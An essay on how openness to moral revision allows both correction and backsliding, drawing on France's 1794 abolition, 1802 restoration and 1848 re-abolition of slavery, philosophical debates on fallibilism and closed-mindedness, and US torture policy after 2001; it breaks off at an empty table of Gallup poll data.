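# Openness to moral revision: how it allows both correction and backsliding

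## What moral revision and moral backsliding are

Moral revision is a change in what a society treats as right or wrong. It can affect what people believe, how they behave or what their laws require. Philosophers mostly discuss it as moral progress, and their most common example is the abolition of slavery. But people who are free to change their moral rules can drop good ones as well as bad ones, and some societies have reversed reforms that later generations had to win again.

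France abolished slavery, restored it, and then abolished it again. On 4 February 1794 the National Convention, the revolutionary parliament, abolished slavery in all French colonies and made every man living there a citizen, whatever his colour. In 1802 the government of Napoleon Bonaparte, then First Consul, brought slavery back. On 27 April 1848 the provisional government of the Second Republic abolished it again, and nearly 250,000 people became free citizens, according to *The abolition of slavery. 1848*, a history from the French national library (BnF).

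The reversal of 1802 took three days from the government's bill to the finished law, according to *1802, le rétablissement de l'esclavage* (2021), a dossier for schoolteachers from the Fondation pour la mémoire de l'esclavage. The Tribunate, the chamber that debated bills, approved it by 54 votes to 27, and the Legislative Body passed it by 211 to 63. In Guadeloupe, Louis Delgrès and the last defenders of emancipation blew up their own camp rather than surrender to the troops Bonaparte had sent. In Saint-Domingue, the richest of the colonies, former slaves defeated the French army and in 1804 founded Haiti.

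A moral commitment is *revisable* if the people who hold it can still change or drop it. The French commitment to slavery was revisable in 1794, and so was the commitment to emancipation in 1802. A *correction* is a revision that replaces a worse moral belief, practice or rule with a better one, and a *regression* does the reverse. *Backsliding* is regression that gives up an earlier gain. A government that invents a new form of persecution regresses. The French government of 1802 also backslid, because people in Guadeloupe and French Guiana had by then been free for eight years.

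### Beliefs, practices and laws

A moral revision can become law without being put into practice. The French Convention abolished slavery everywhere, but abolition took effect only in Saint-Domingue, Guadeloupe and French Guiana. Britain occupied Martinique and kept slavery there. Colonists on Réunion and the Île de France (now Mauritius) refused to apply the decree, on the pretext that nobody had officially sent it to them. The historian Gauvin remarks in *Abolition slavery* that Réunion experienced only the second abolition.

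So whether France backslid in 1802 depends partly on the island. In The Napoleon Series' translation, *Law for Re-establishing Slavery in the French Colonies* (2000), the legislature ordered that slavery "shall be maintained" in the colonies Britain was handing back and in those beyond the Cape of Good Hope. Enslaved people on Réunion would have noticed no immediate change, because the legal right to freedom they lost had never been honoured there.

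Most of the backsliding does not appear in the text of the May law. Daily life also changed in Guadeloupe, where that law did not apply. The legal historians Niort and Richard, in *L'arrêté consulaire du 16 juillet 1802 rétablissant l'esclavage à la Guadeloupe*, trace the restoration there to a separate order of 16 July. The Fondation Napoléon's *Le rétablissement de l'esclavage par Napoléon* (2020) reports that Bonaparte had also instructed his colonial governors to restore slavery wherever they judged the moment right.

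Practice can also change before the law does. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue revolted in August 1791. Two years later the Republic's commissioners on the island, unable to contain the revolt and afraid of a British invasion, proclaimed general freedom. The Convention voted to abolish slavery only after that. In Martinique, a revolt on 22 May 1848 forced the authorities to proclaim abolition the next day, before the decree had arrived from Paris.

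Some laws remain after the practice they governed has ended. The Code noir, the royal ordinance of 1685 that regulated colonial slavery, had no effect after 1848, but no legislature had expressly repealed it, as the deputy Mathiasin (2026) explained to the National Assembly in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi portant abrogation du Code noir*. Lawyers regarded it as implicitly repealed because later law was incompatible with it. The Senate voted unanimously for express repeal on 20 October 2026 (*Code noir*, France-Guyane, 2026), and the law followed on 2 November (Fontan, *Le Code noir officiellement abrogé*, 2026). The repeal changed nobody's legal position, but it mattered a great deal to many descendants of enslaved people.

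Beliefs are harder to date than laws. In December 1799 Bonaparte promised the people of Saint-Domingue that the liberty and equality of Black people would never suffer any change. The Fondation Napoléon takes him at his word and holds that he had no intention at that point of undoing abolition. But the reason he gave the Council of State in August 1800 was strategic. Without emancipation, he said, the island would belong to the English, and the freed population would serve France as soldiers if needed. Whether abolition was good was, he told the councillors, not the question. In May 1802 he told the same body: "I am for the whites, because I am white." The Fondation pour la mémoire de l'esclavage reads this record as opportunism with no principle behind it in either direction. If that is right, France had for some years a good law whose chief guardian did not share the belief behind it. (Why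 such commitments give way is a question about the causes of regression, which need separate treatment.)

Julia Hermann argues in Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* that beliefs and practices change each other, because people work out what justice means partly by drafting laws, trying out policies and running into injustice. She disputes the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams's view that people normally gain a deeper grasp of a concept such as justice first and then build it into their institutions. The French record fits Hermann's view better. The rebels of Saint-Domingue drew on the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, but it took their revolt to make the deputies in Paris apply it to them.

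Hermann adds that a change counts as moral progress proper only if both beliefs and practices improve. Even if that is right for progress, requiring both to worsen would be a poor condition for regression, because the people of Guadeloupe lost their freedom in July 1802 whether or not anyone's convictions had changed.

### Changes that are not regression

Many moral changes are neither improvements nor declines. A community can change its mourning customs, for example, without making anyone worse off. Other changes are hard to rank, but Jamieson (2002) points out in *Is There Progress in Morality?* that a claim of progress does not require a complete ranking of all possible states of affairs. Someone may know that A is better than B, and therefore that moving from B to A was progress, without knowing how C compares with either.

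The settlement after 1848 contains a C of this kind. Freedom was better than slavery, but the state compensated the slave owners and gave the freed people nothing. Abolitionists disagreed sharply about paying the owners. Victor Schoelcher, who chaired the abolition commission, had proposed compensating the formerly enslaved, and he eventually accepted payment to the owners on pragmatic grounds. Mathiasin is glad that Parliament repealed the compensation law in 2017. Someone can be unsure whether paying the owners was acceptable for the sake of a quick abolition, or a second wrong, and still be quite sure that abolition was right. Disagreement about one part of a reform does not put the whole reform in dispute, nor does it show that the disputed part has no right answer.

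A third kind of change corrects a moral error but can look like regression. It happens when a society stops punishing conduct that was never wrong, which leaves it with fewer moral rules than before. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell call the discarded rules "surplus moral constraints" and count their removal as progress. So one cannot measure regression by counting prohibitions or by whether a generation is less strict than its parents.

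But "surplus" is itself a moral judgment. Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that they assume a broadly liberal morality. The philosopher Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, shares their conclusion but sees why readers who do not start from liberal premises would find it unsatisfying. Those readers may see the same change as a loss. Anyone who dislikes a reform, even one that protects people, can also describe it as an overreach that should be cut back.

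### Who judges the direction of a change

A substantive way to tell correction from backsliding is to compare the old and new commitments against a moral standard. In Sauer's simple version, a society progresses when it works more freely and more equally for more people. By that standard, the direction of change in 1794, 1802 and 1848 is obvious.

The usual worry about judging moral change is where the standard comes from. Someone who grew up in Imperial China would have seen the point of foot binding and been as confident about it as a modern European is about human rights. Sauer replies first that the direction of moral change is often not arbitrary. Many moral views grew out of struggles and learning within the societies that held the older ones, just as modern biology grew out of the failures of earlier explanations. He proposes a test adapted from John Stuart Mill, which is to ask which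 arrangement people prefer once they have tried both. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. His second reply is that past societies were never unanimous, and the slaves were not among those who thought slavery was fine.

France in 1802 is a counterexample to the first reply as Sauer states it. Its legislature voted by a wide margin to restore slavery, eight years after an earlier legislature had abolished it. The second reply can help defend the test, because the men who voted were not the people who had lived under both systems. Those who had been enslaved and then freed, in Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue, went to war to stay free. But this defence requires first deciding that their experience counts for more than the planters' experience of lost income, which is already a substantive moral judgement. The test may still be a good one, but it can't supply the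 standard without such a judgement.

The procedural answer is based on how a change came about. Rahel Jaeggi, a critical theorist in the Frankfurt tradition, defends a version of it in *Progress and Regression*. For her, progress is a learning process in which people respond to crises by enlarging their experience and their capacity to reflect on it, and regression is a condition that blocks such learning. She takes this approach partly because she distrusts rankings that place some peoples ahead of others, which colonial powers used to justify domination. In the French case, for example, Bonaparte complained in May 1802 that the Convention had given liberty to "men who had no civilisation".

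A procedure can bear on progress in more than one way, and *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) adapts a distinction from John Rawls to sort them out:

- In *perfect* procedural progress, the procedure is guaranteed to produce a change that is good by some independent standard.
- In *imperfect* procedural progress, it is only more or less likely to.
- In *pure* procedural progress there is no independent standard, and a change counts as progress solely because the right procedure produced it.

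The paper's test case is Philip Kitcher's theory, in which the right procedure is a conversation that includes everyone the decision might affect. The participants have the best available information and treat one another sympathetically and as equals. A change is progressive if it would survive an indefinite series of such conversations.

The vote of 1802 fails Kitcher's conditions badly, so both answers agree about it. The abolitions are harder cases, because both were corrections but neither was much like a conversation among equals. The Convention did hear from Saint-Domingue: three deputies from the colony, one of them Black, joined it the day before the vote. But the vote ratified what an armed uprising had already won. The abolition of 1848 came from a provisional government acting in haste after a revolution.

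That supports Sauer's main complaint about Jaeggi, that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. Learning is not sufficient because the Wannsee Conference, where Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, also fits the description of people applying what they had learned to a problem. Opening marriage to gay couples shows that progress can happen without learning, because the state makes an existing institution available to people it had excluded for no good reason, and nobody has to acquire a new capacity for solving problems. Sauer's other example, the banning of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, is weaker, since regulators plainly did learn something from the harm. He also doubts that the procedural answer avoids ranking societies, because if progress is a learning process, a society that has not gone through it has progressed less.

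Jaeggi could answer that Wannsee was a collapse of reflection, not a form of learning. Kitcher could answer that the conference excluded its victims. These are good answers, but they work because they bring moral content into the procedure, about whose experience counts, who must take part, and on what terms. Kitcher's version also faces a problem he calls false consciousness. If women in a patriarchal society have come to accept that certain lives are not for them, nobody complains, and the subject may never come up even in a perfectly sympathetic conversation. He proposes that societies periodically review their restrictions even when no one objects.

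On balance, the substantive answer seems hard to do without. Procedure still matters as imperfect evidence. A law deserves suspicion, even before anyone reads it, if the legislature passed it in three days without hearing from the people it would enslave.

### Backsliding that passes for correction

None of this would have stopped the legislators of 1802, because many of them thought they were correcting a mistake. According to *Le rétablissement de l'esclavage* (2021), from the French education ministry's Éduscol, the majority feeling at the time, "sincere or hypocritical", was that abolition had been a fine utopia applied too fast and too soon, against the higher interests of the nation.

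In 1800 Le Févre-Lézon, a former notary from Saint-Domingue, published *Mémoire justificatif*, a defence of slavery with a draft law. He wanted to destroy the "fatal error" of confusing the equality of persons with equality of political rights, which he blamed for part of France's misfortunes. A year later the naturalist Julien-Joseph Virey ranked the human races in what he presented as science. A deputy who read and trusted such authors could have voted for slavery believing that he was better informed than the deputies of 1794.

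Not everyone was sincere. In a November 1801 proclamation that travelled with an army, Bonaparte assured the people of Saint-Domingue that the Republic would never let anyone take their freedom. The following August he wrote to his navy minister about secret instructions to prepare French Guiana for the return of slavery. Historians probably cannot establish who was sincere and who was cynical in 1802. But the cynics also needed a public argument, and the one available to them was that abolition had gone wrong.

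Under the substantive answer, people judge a change by the standard they hold at the time. If that standard has got worse, they will see the earlier gain as a mistake. Under the procedural answer, they have to judge whether their own procedure was sound. The law of 1802 passed through two chambers and met real opposition in both, but a deputy who thought Black people unfit for freedom is unlikely to have seen their absence from the chambers as a defect. Later generations can see the defect, but the second abolition came 46 years after the law.

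The French constitution of 1795 ruled out slavery in the colonies by placing them under the same law as the mainland. This was a form of entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. It lasted four years, until Bonaparte's new constitution provided that special laws would govern the colonies. Stronger entrenchment might have preserved the abolition of 1794. But if the legislators who restored slavery in 1802 had been able to entrench their own law that strongly, the abolitionists of 1848 would have had to overcome that protection.

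## The argument for keeping moral commitments open to revision

People in earlier centuries were often certain of moral views that almost nobody now defends. *Fallibilism* is the view that any belief may be mistaken, however sure its holder feels. The usual argument for revisability applies it to a society's moral commitments:

1. Past societies were confidently wrong about grave moral matters.
2. People today have no good reason to think their own society exempt.
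3. A society can repair a moral error only where it can still revise the commitment at fault.
4. So a society should keep its moral commitments revisable.

Most of the reasoning comes from John Stuart Mill and the philosopher Evan Williams, who draw different practical lessons from it. Mill argues for complete freedom of discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). Williams, in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), also wants society to be able to change its laws and way of life quickly once it finds out what it is doing wrong.

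### Past error and present confidence

Williams calls wrongdoing a *moral catastrophe* when it is serious and large in scale and ordinary citizens share the blame with their leaders. He thinks most societies have committed such wrongs without recognising them. The Romans, for instance, were proud of abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Mill's most striking example is the emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considers one of the gentlest and wisest rulers in history. Marcus Aurelius persecuted the Christians because he believed their religion would dissolve society.

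It is unclear how common sincerity was, since Williams admits that he is not a historian and is giving his own impression. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* argues that false moral views were often not the problem. The emperor Ashoka forbade the slaughter of animals in the third century BCE, yet factory farming still exists. The essay tentatively suggests that people regularly do what they know to be wrong.

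The French restoration of slavery probably involved both people who sincerely believed it was right and people who knew it was wrong. That is compatible with premise 1, which requires only that sincere error was common, not that it was the only cause. A country that keeps slaves out of greed also has to be able to repeal its slave laws. The objection weakens premise 2 more, because wrongs that people committed knowingly are no evidence that anyone today has a blind spot.

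Williams defends premise 2 mainly by arguing that it would be "un-Copernican" to assume that our own generation is the first to get morality right. His parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, and he expects the first generation with fully correct values to have parents whose values were nearly correct. Mill similarly argues that the causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking, so his confidence in the opinions around him is partly an accident of birth.

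Williams also has an argument that does not depend on history. He lists practices that might turn out to be catastrophic, such as the treatment of animals, the use of prisons and the neglect of poverty abroad. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that each of 15 such practices is acceptable, and the questions are independent. That person should be only about 46 per cent confident (0.95^15) that all 15 are acceptable.

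The result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If no two of the 15 possible errors can both be real, the chance of no error drops to 1 − (15 × 0.05), or 25 per cent. If a single moral outlook supports all 15 judgements, so that they are all right or all wrong together, the chance could be as high as 95 per cent. Williams mentions only the first possibility, which strengthens his argument. Still, he is probably right that a full list would be much longer than 15 and that some items deserve more than 5 per cent doubt.

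But the person in the example is still 95 per cent confident about each practice, and may be much more confident about some commitments, such as the ban on slavery. Premise 2 gives them reason to expect an error somewhere, but not to doubt everything equally.

### From fallibility to revisability

Mill credits whatever good sense people have to their ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He thinks experience alone is not enough, because people have to argue about what it means.

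Mill argues that acting on a belief is very different from shielding it from challenge. He is answering the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on beliefs that may be wrong, so they may also suppress opinions they think harmful. In his view, people may presume an opinion true because critics have had every chance to refute it and have failed. A government that forbids criticism destroys the grounds for that presumption. By this reasoning, a legislature can ban slavery and punish slave traders, as long as it leaves people free to argue that the ban is a mistake.

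Williams argues that to repair an error, a society needs both free discussion to recognise it and the ability to change. It may be unable to change for mundane reasons. It may be too poor to compensate the people it wronged, it may have built towns in which nobody can manage without a car, or its constitution may be too rigid. He criticises the Eighteenth Amendment, which wrote Prohibition into the United States Constitution, because a later majority with first-hand experience of the policy could not end it without a supermajority. He proposes that legislatures use sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it.

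The word "only" in premise 3 is a little too strong, because revolutions and wars sometimes overturn rules that no lawful procedure could change. But they are destructive and tend to come late, so the premise is easier to defend as a claim about the harm and delay involved in correction.

### Wrong revisions

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. A society that can correct its moral errors can also reverse those corrections, as French deputies did in 1802 when they voted to restore colonial slavery. If the past shows that moral confidence is unreliable, the same doubt applies to confidence that an inherited commitment is a mistake.

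Mill and Williams both provide material for this objection. Mill remarks that in his day attempts to revive past evils were as frequent as attempts to introduce new benefits, and that most progress merely swaps one partial truth for another. Prohibition, Williams's example of a bad rule, was a confident reform. Williams's sunset clauses also look much less attractive when the law protects somebody. If the Convention had attached one to its 1794 decree abolishing slavery, emancipation would have lapsed without the vote that Bonaparte needed to end it.

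A fallibilist can reply that wrong revisions are themselves open to revision, as the second French abolition of slavery shows, but that correction came too late for people who died in slavery between 1802 and 1848. Mill offers a stronger argument. He dismisses as sentimental the idea that truth always prevails over persecution, but he thinks people keep rediscovering a suppressed truth until it reappears at a favourable time. This may well describe abolitionism, but errors also reappear, and Mill does not show that they do so less often.

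Williams's own account of recognition contains a better reply. He says that a society that did not know what it was doing wrong would change at random, and so would be as likely to get worse as to get better. He offers this as a reason to invest in moral and scientific inquiry, but it also means that his conclusion holds on a condition. Revisability is worth having to the extent that revisions follow good reasons more often than bad ones, and the margin required can be partly calculated.

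Mill also argues that discussion protects the commitments a society has got right. People who have never heard a true belief challenged hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They forget the reasons for it, and eventually what it means. Such beliefs, he says, are apt to collapse "before the slightest semblance of an argument". If so, a ban on defending slavery would in time make abolition less secure. Mill's evidence is mostly his observation of Christians who recite the Gospels but live by local custom, so his claim is only a plausible psychological hypothesis. He still welcomes the gradual settling of disputed questions, and asks only that teachers find some substitute for the missing opponents.

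After these replies, the argument still supports keeping revision possible and discussion free, but not making every commitment easy to change, which Williams sometimes recommends.

### The case for firmness

Some philosophers hold that a decent person treats certain questions as closed. In 1958 Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that she did not want to argue with someone who really thinks, in advance of any emergency, that a government might be right to procure the judicial execution of an innocent person. Such a person, she wrote, "shows a corrupt mind". Forma de Vida's *Two Cases of Moral Corruption* reads her as excluding people from philosophical discussion. Strictly, she wanted to exclude the act from consideration, though refusing to argue with someone has much the same effect in practice.

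Anscombe had reasons for this beyond disgust. She held that a just person habitually refuses to take part in injustice whatever the consequences, so someone who waits to see what the consequences are has already partly given up that refusal. She also distrusted the imaginary cases that philosophers use to loosen such prohibitions. In one, a government must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. The case allows only two choices, but a real government might stall or arrange an escape. She believed that practising on such cases makes people more willing to consent to similar acts in real life. She was more lenient towards someone who wavers in an actual crisis, whom she considered merely tempted in the normal way.

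She thought it good for anyone to suspect that they might be going wrong in some way they could not see, and she put little trust in the conventional standards of any society. These views are close to Williams's first two premises. Her refusal to argue applied only to a few acts whose injustice is plain from their description, so it was not a rejection of fallibilism in general.

Mill had argued a century earlier that people make their worst mistakes when they suppress an opinion as immoral. His leading example is Socrates, an innocent man whom an Athenian court sentenced to death for impiety and corrupting the young. Mill thought the court honestly believed him guilty. Its members could have fully accepted Anscombe's principle and still voted for death, because the principle, though sound, doesn't specify who counts as innocent. To judge that correctly, they needed to be open to argument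 about what they were treating as a crime.

Jeremy Fantl defends closed-mindedness from the theory of knowledge. By his definition, people are open-minded towards an argument if they are willing to become less confident when they have spent time on it, find every step compelling and cannot locate a flaw. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, summarises the case his 2018 book makes against always being open in this way:

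- People can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though they have met an argument against it that they cannot fault.
- People who know something should do whatever it gives them decisive reason to do. Those who know that a glass contains petrol should normally not drink from it.
- The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it.

If people know that slavery is wrong, they also know that any argument for it is misleading, and they may disregard it without refuting it. Most people treat the ancient philosopher Zeno's arguments that nothing moves in the same way. They can't find the mistake, but they still believe in motion.

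Mill held nearly the opposite view, that a person who cannot refute the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring either opinion and should suspend judgement. That seems too strict, because it would leave most people undecided about whether anything moves. But Fantl's position also has a difficulty. He concedes that people who wrongly think they know something will misapply his principle, but answers that this does not make the principle false. Similarly, it is true that a dish without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy, even though a cook who is wrong about the ingredients may kill a guest.

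This is a fair defence of the principle as logic, but the principle is more worrying as a policy for a whole society. A society that disregards arguments against whatever it thinks it knows will do so just as readily when it is wrong. Marcus Aurelius, for example, would have claimed to know that Christianity was false.

Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, accepts that people may dismiss some arguments they cannot answer, such as an industry-funded paper denying that smoking causes cancer. But Ballantyne would base the dismissal on expert consensus and the writers' bias, because an amateur's sense that something is obvious is unreliable. Fantl replies that nobody needs to be a moral philosopher to know that certain acts are horribly wrong, and he seems right. Consensus is also a poor guide in ethics if the fallibilist's first premise is true, since the societies that were wrong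 about slavery had a consensus too.

A calculation with invented numbers helps to compare Mill's advice with Fantl's. Suppose a reader who is 99.9 per cent sure that slavery is wrong comes across an argument for it. The reader would fail to find a flaw in the argument half the time if slavery is wrong, and nine times in ten if it is not. If the reader finds no flaw, Bayes' rule puts the reader's confidence at about 99.8 per cent. In this case, Mill's advice to suspend judgement would be a great overreaction, and Fantl's advice not to move at all would be almost exactly right.

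After twelve such arguments, all independent of each other, the reader's confidence should be a little under 50 per cent. Someone who dismissed them one at a time would never notice their combined effect. In practice, arguments for slavery are far from independent, because they rely on the same few claims about race, labour and property. A reader with good grounds for rejecting those claims can reject many arguments at once.

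### Discussing, changing one's mind and acting

Much of this dispute comes from using the word "openness" for willingness to discuss a question, willingness to change one's mind about it, and willingness to act on the change. A person can have some of these without the others. Fantl himself allows for closed-minded engagement, in which people work through an argument to persuade someone or satisfy their curiosity, with no intention of changing their minds. For Ballantyne, being open-minded may just be a commitment to keep thinking, with no promise to change or keep one's view.

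Writers in Britain debated returning freed people to forced labour some fifteen years after Parliament abolished slavery in the West Indies. In *Occasional Discourse on the Negro Question* (1849), Carlyle argued in openly racist terms that sugar was rotting in the fields because Black West Indians could feed themselves on half an hour's work a day. He reasoned that everyone has a duty to work, so landowners should compel the freed people to do it. Mill answered him in the same magazine with *The Negro Question* (1850).

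Mill was willing to discuss the proposal. He pointed to customs returns showing that sugar crops had fallen little since slavery, and asked why the duty to work did not apply to white proprietors who did none. He also noticed that Carlyle preferred to call the labourers servants, and that the plan to undo emancipation came "by way of a great reform". A public that still used "slavery" as a term of abuse but had forgotten why might have accepted forced labour under another name. Mill's later point about dead dogma seems right here, and it is a good reason to debate such proposals.

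The discussion also had drawbacks. A New Orleans magazine reprinted Carlyle's essay and, in an admiring introduction, told Northern "fanaticism" to pause and reflect. *Littell's Living Age*, in Boston, printed Mill's reply as well, with a note that readers now had both sides. Carlyle did not change his position. According to the HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought, he is not known to have answered Mill, and in 1853 he reissued the essay as a pamphlet. This is consistent with Mill's view in *On Liberty* that open argument often makes partisans worse but benefits calmer bystanders.

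A person can be willing to discuss slavery without being willing to host every debate about it. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that when harmful false beliefs are spreading, there is good reason to engage at least some of the people who hold them. Fantl argues that it is sometimes wrong to invite speakers to a campus if one knows that what they say is false and demeaning. These claims are compatible, because answering an argument that is already public is different from commissioning it. Mill, for example, answered Carlyle's essay after it was in print.

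Mill showed little sign of being willing to change his mind. He wrote that even if white people were born far more intelligent, it would be no less monstrous to say that they had a right to subdue others by force. He thus ruled out in advance a kind of evidence that Carlyle thought decisive. His own rule about unanswered arguments did not require him to waver, because he believed he had answered this one. A fallibilist can be as certain as Mill was and still grant that some consideration they cannot foresee might show their judgement to be wrong.

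Mill was even firmer about action, praising the abolitionists as people who would settle for nothing less than slavery's "utter and irrevocable extinction". He was willing to argue with Carlyle in public, and he also admired people who had tried to make sure that no such argument could ever be put into practice. Even readers who found Carlyle convincing would have had good reason not to act on his argument, since they might be mistaken and other people would suffer for it.

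But defenders of slavery can separate talk from action too. In 1861 the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked further amendments on the subject. Americans could have kept discussing slavery, and could all have come to think it wrong, but the federal government would still have had no lawful way to end it. Williams says that even slavery's supporters should have opposed the amendment, because they might turn out to be wrong. An abolitionist who wants abolition to be irrevocable has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to it.

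Mill's account of correction suggests which moral commitments should be firm. He says people can rely on their judgement only while they keep the means of correcting it constantly at hand. A law restoring slavery takes away some of those means because it silences the people best placed to testify that it is a mistake, whereas slavery's defenders can still publish under a law against it. A fallibilist therefore has a reason to hold firm on personal freedom and free speech, since later corrections depend on them, but this reason does not extend to putting Prohibition in a constitution.

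## Why societies give up moral views they had reached

How firmly a society should hold its good commitments depends partly on what makes societies abandon them. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer one of the few worked-out theories of this in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They concentrate on *inclusive* morality, which extends moral concern to people outside one's own group. They argue that a society that has reached it can go back to excluding outsiders when its members believe that outsiders threaten them, whether or not the threat is real.

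### Fear of outsiders

The theory has five steps:

1. For most of human evolution, strangers could bring violence, disease or competition for scarce food. People therefore inherited a disposition to shut outsiders out.
2. The disposition is conditional. Buchanan and Powell compare it to the armour that water fleas grow only when they detect predators. In safe and prosperous surroundings it mostly stays dormant and inclusive morality can spread, which is why they call inclusive morality a "luxury good".
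3. If the harsh conditions return, inclusive gains tend to erode.
4. The gains also erode if enough people merely believe that the conditions have returned, because the disposition responds to perceived threats.
5. Ordinary biases make such beliefs easy to acquire, and powerful people sometimes have an interest in spreading them.

Step 4 matters most. Sauer points out in *Moral Teleology* that it makes step 3 almost redundant, since people who failed to notice the harsh conditions they lived in might not become exclusive either. Buchanan and Powell can probably accept this, because people usually notice wars and epidemics. But then the theory is mostly about how beliefs about danger spread.

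The biases in step 5 are well known in psychology. Young children sort people into groups and assume that the members of each group share a hidden nature. Adults who hear of one violent outsider tend to conclude that the outsider's whole group is violent, but they don't generalise in the same way from an outsider who is kind. They also blame an outsider's bad behaviour on character and their own group's on circumstances.

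Buchanan and Powell explain the lopsidedness by the harm each kind of mistake did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trusting a dangerous stranger did an early human 100 times as much harm as avoiding a harmless one. Avoiding strangers was then the better choice whenever more than about 1 per cent of them were dangerous. People who evolved under those odds would be wrong about most of the strangers they feared.

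Bad information also contributes to moral backsliding. Leaders who want to stir up hatred first persuade people that some group is different in kind, and then that its members are less than human. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as rats and bacilli, and propaganda before the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches. These images suggest infection and weaken the inhibition against cruelty to other people. Propagandists rely on people's existing trust in teachers, doctors, scientists and the media. The resulting fear can also produce conditions that seem to confirm it, because a group that expects attack may arm itself, and a population forced into a ghetto may well have more disease and crime.

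### How well the evidence supports the theory

The theory predicts that regressions with little else in common will share imagery of disease, scarcity and parasitism. Buchanan and Powell's main case is the eugenics movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Eugenicists held that poverty, crime and drunkenness came from hereditary defects, that people with these defects were having more children than everyone else, and that charity and welfare were making matters worse. They believed civilisation was at stake, so they argued for setting aside ordinary rights, as a government might in a plague. In its 1926 "catechism", an American eugenics society calculated what the descendants of one fictional family would cost the public.

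Eugenics fits the theory well, and it shows that the feared outsiders can be members of the same society. But Buchanan and Powell chose their cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases are weak tests of it. A fair test would include periods of real hardship without moral backsliding, and would check whether campaigners for good causes use the same imagery less often. Buchanan and Powell accept that perhaps no single observation could falsify their account, but reply that falsifiability is no longer the gold standard and that a theory should add to what people can explain. That seems too lenient here, since almost any outbreak of hatred will look afterwards like a response to a perceived threat.

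They do not claim to explain every regression. For instance, the French deputies who restored slavery in 1802 were protecting colonial interests at least as much as they were reacting to fear.

In their review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) broadly accept the book's account of moral psychology but think it undervalues local attachments. They argue that the states and global markets that helped inclusive morality spread have also weakened families and communities, so a society can progress in one respect and regress in another. They see climate change as a future test of the book's theory. If the theory is right, climate change could be disastrous for moral progress, because it threatens people's actual security and will make the world look more dangerous.

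Sauer worries that, if the theory is right, inclusion is least achievable in the poor and violent places where it matters most. He proposes relying less on widening people's sympathies and more on institutions that don't depend on sympathy.

### Torture after 2001

Societies can also regress when a moral prohibition weakens. Buchanan and Powell call the dropping of unnecessary moral constraints "proper de-moralization". David Borman's *Regressive De-Moralization* (2022) examines the harmful counterpart, in which morality stops regulating conduct that it should regulate. Borman, a contractualist, bases moral rules on agreement among the people who live under them. He considers regressive de-moralization historically well documented and a present danger.

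The United States' ban on torture is a useful case because it had seemed secure. In *How Norms Die*, Kutz (2014) describes how the ban became established. The country ratified the UN Convention Against Torture in 1994 and made torture a federal crime. The military trained interrogators to expect prosecution if they coerced prisoners, and interrogators came to take professional pride in doing without torture. The Clinton administration did hand captives over to allies who tortured, but Kutz reads its insistence on deniability as a sign that the ban had force at home.

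After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA hired two psychologists to turn a course that taught American soldiers to resist torture into interrogation methods, including waterboarding. Justice Department lawyers wrote memos that interrogators could use as a defence if prosecuted. Over the next five years or so, interrogators abused hundreds of detainees, even though the statute that made torture a crime remained in force.

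Kutz divides the death of a norm into stages. Officials begin to discuss options that nobody would previously have raised. They stop treating the rule as absolute and weigh it against other considerations. Later they see it mainly as an obstacle to get around, and in the end nobody mentions it even for show. He thinks "the utilitarianism of fear" defeated the torture ban. Only American lives saved and other lives lost seemed relevant, and if the feared attack was terrible enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it seemed to justify anything. Anscombe had feared a similar effect from philosophers' imaginary emergencies.

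This was only partly de-moralization. The lawyers treated the ban on torture as an obstacle, but Kutz also notes that supporters of torture had to be able to see it as an ethical choice. They gave up the absolute prohibition but still judged interrogation in moral terms.

Buchanan and Powell's theory fits the officials quite well, since Kutz reports panic among them, including fear that terrorists would target them personally. The theory fits the public much less well. In November 2001, when fear of another attack was presumably near its height, 66 per cent of Americans in one poll said they could not envision a scenario in which they would support torturing terrorism suspects. From 2004 onwards, according to Kutz, no more than 32 per cent said they always opposed it. The questions differed, but the gap is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

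According to *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009*, by Gronke, Rejali and colleagues, most Americans did not support torture under President Bush, although many journalists and politicians came to believe they had. Pew Research Center's *Public Remains Divided Over Use of Torture* (2009) reports that in April 2009, just after Bush left office, 49 per cent of respondents thought torturing suspected terrorists was often or sometimes justified, and 47 per cent thought it rarely or never was. Later that year the share who thought it often or sometimes justified reached 54 per cent. Common Dreams (2009) quotes Pew as saying this was the first majority in more than five years of polling on the question. By then the Bush administration had ended its torture programme and President Obama had banned torture by executive order.

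So most of the public seems to have shifted after the officials did. People may have become used to the practice, or taken their view from leaders who defended it. Euphemism probably helped too. The American Conservative's *Torture and Public Opinion* reports that 81 per cent of Americans opposed electric shock when pollsters named it, and that between 58 and 81 per cent opposed waterboarding. Many people who accepted "torture" in the abstract apparently still rejected these methods.

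### The polls on same-sex relations

American opinion on same-sex relations is a case of the opposite kind, in which a prohibition that had been fading has regained some support. Every May since 2001, the polling company Gallup has read people a list of issues and asked whether each is morally acceptable or morally wrong, "regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal". These are the percentages who answered "morally acceptable", from Gallup (2026):

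| Years | What the question named | Morally acceptable (%), year by year |
|---|---|---|
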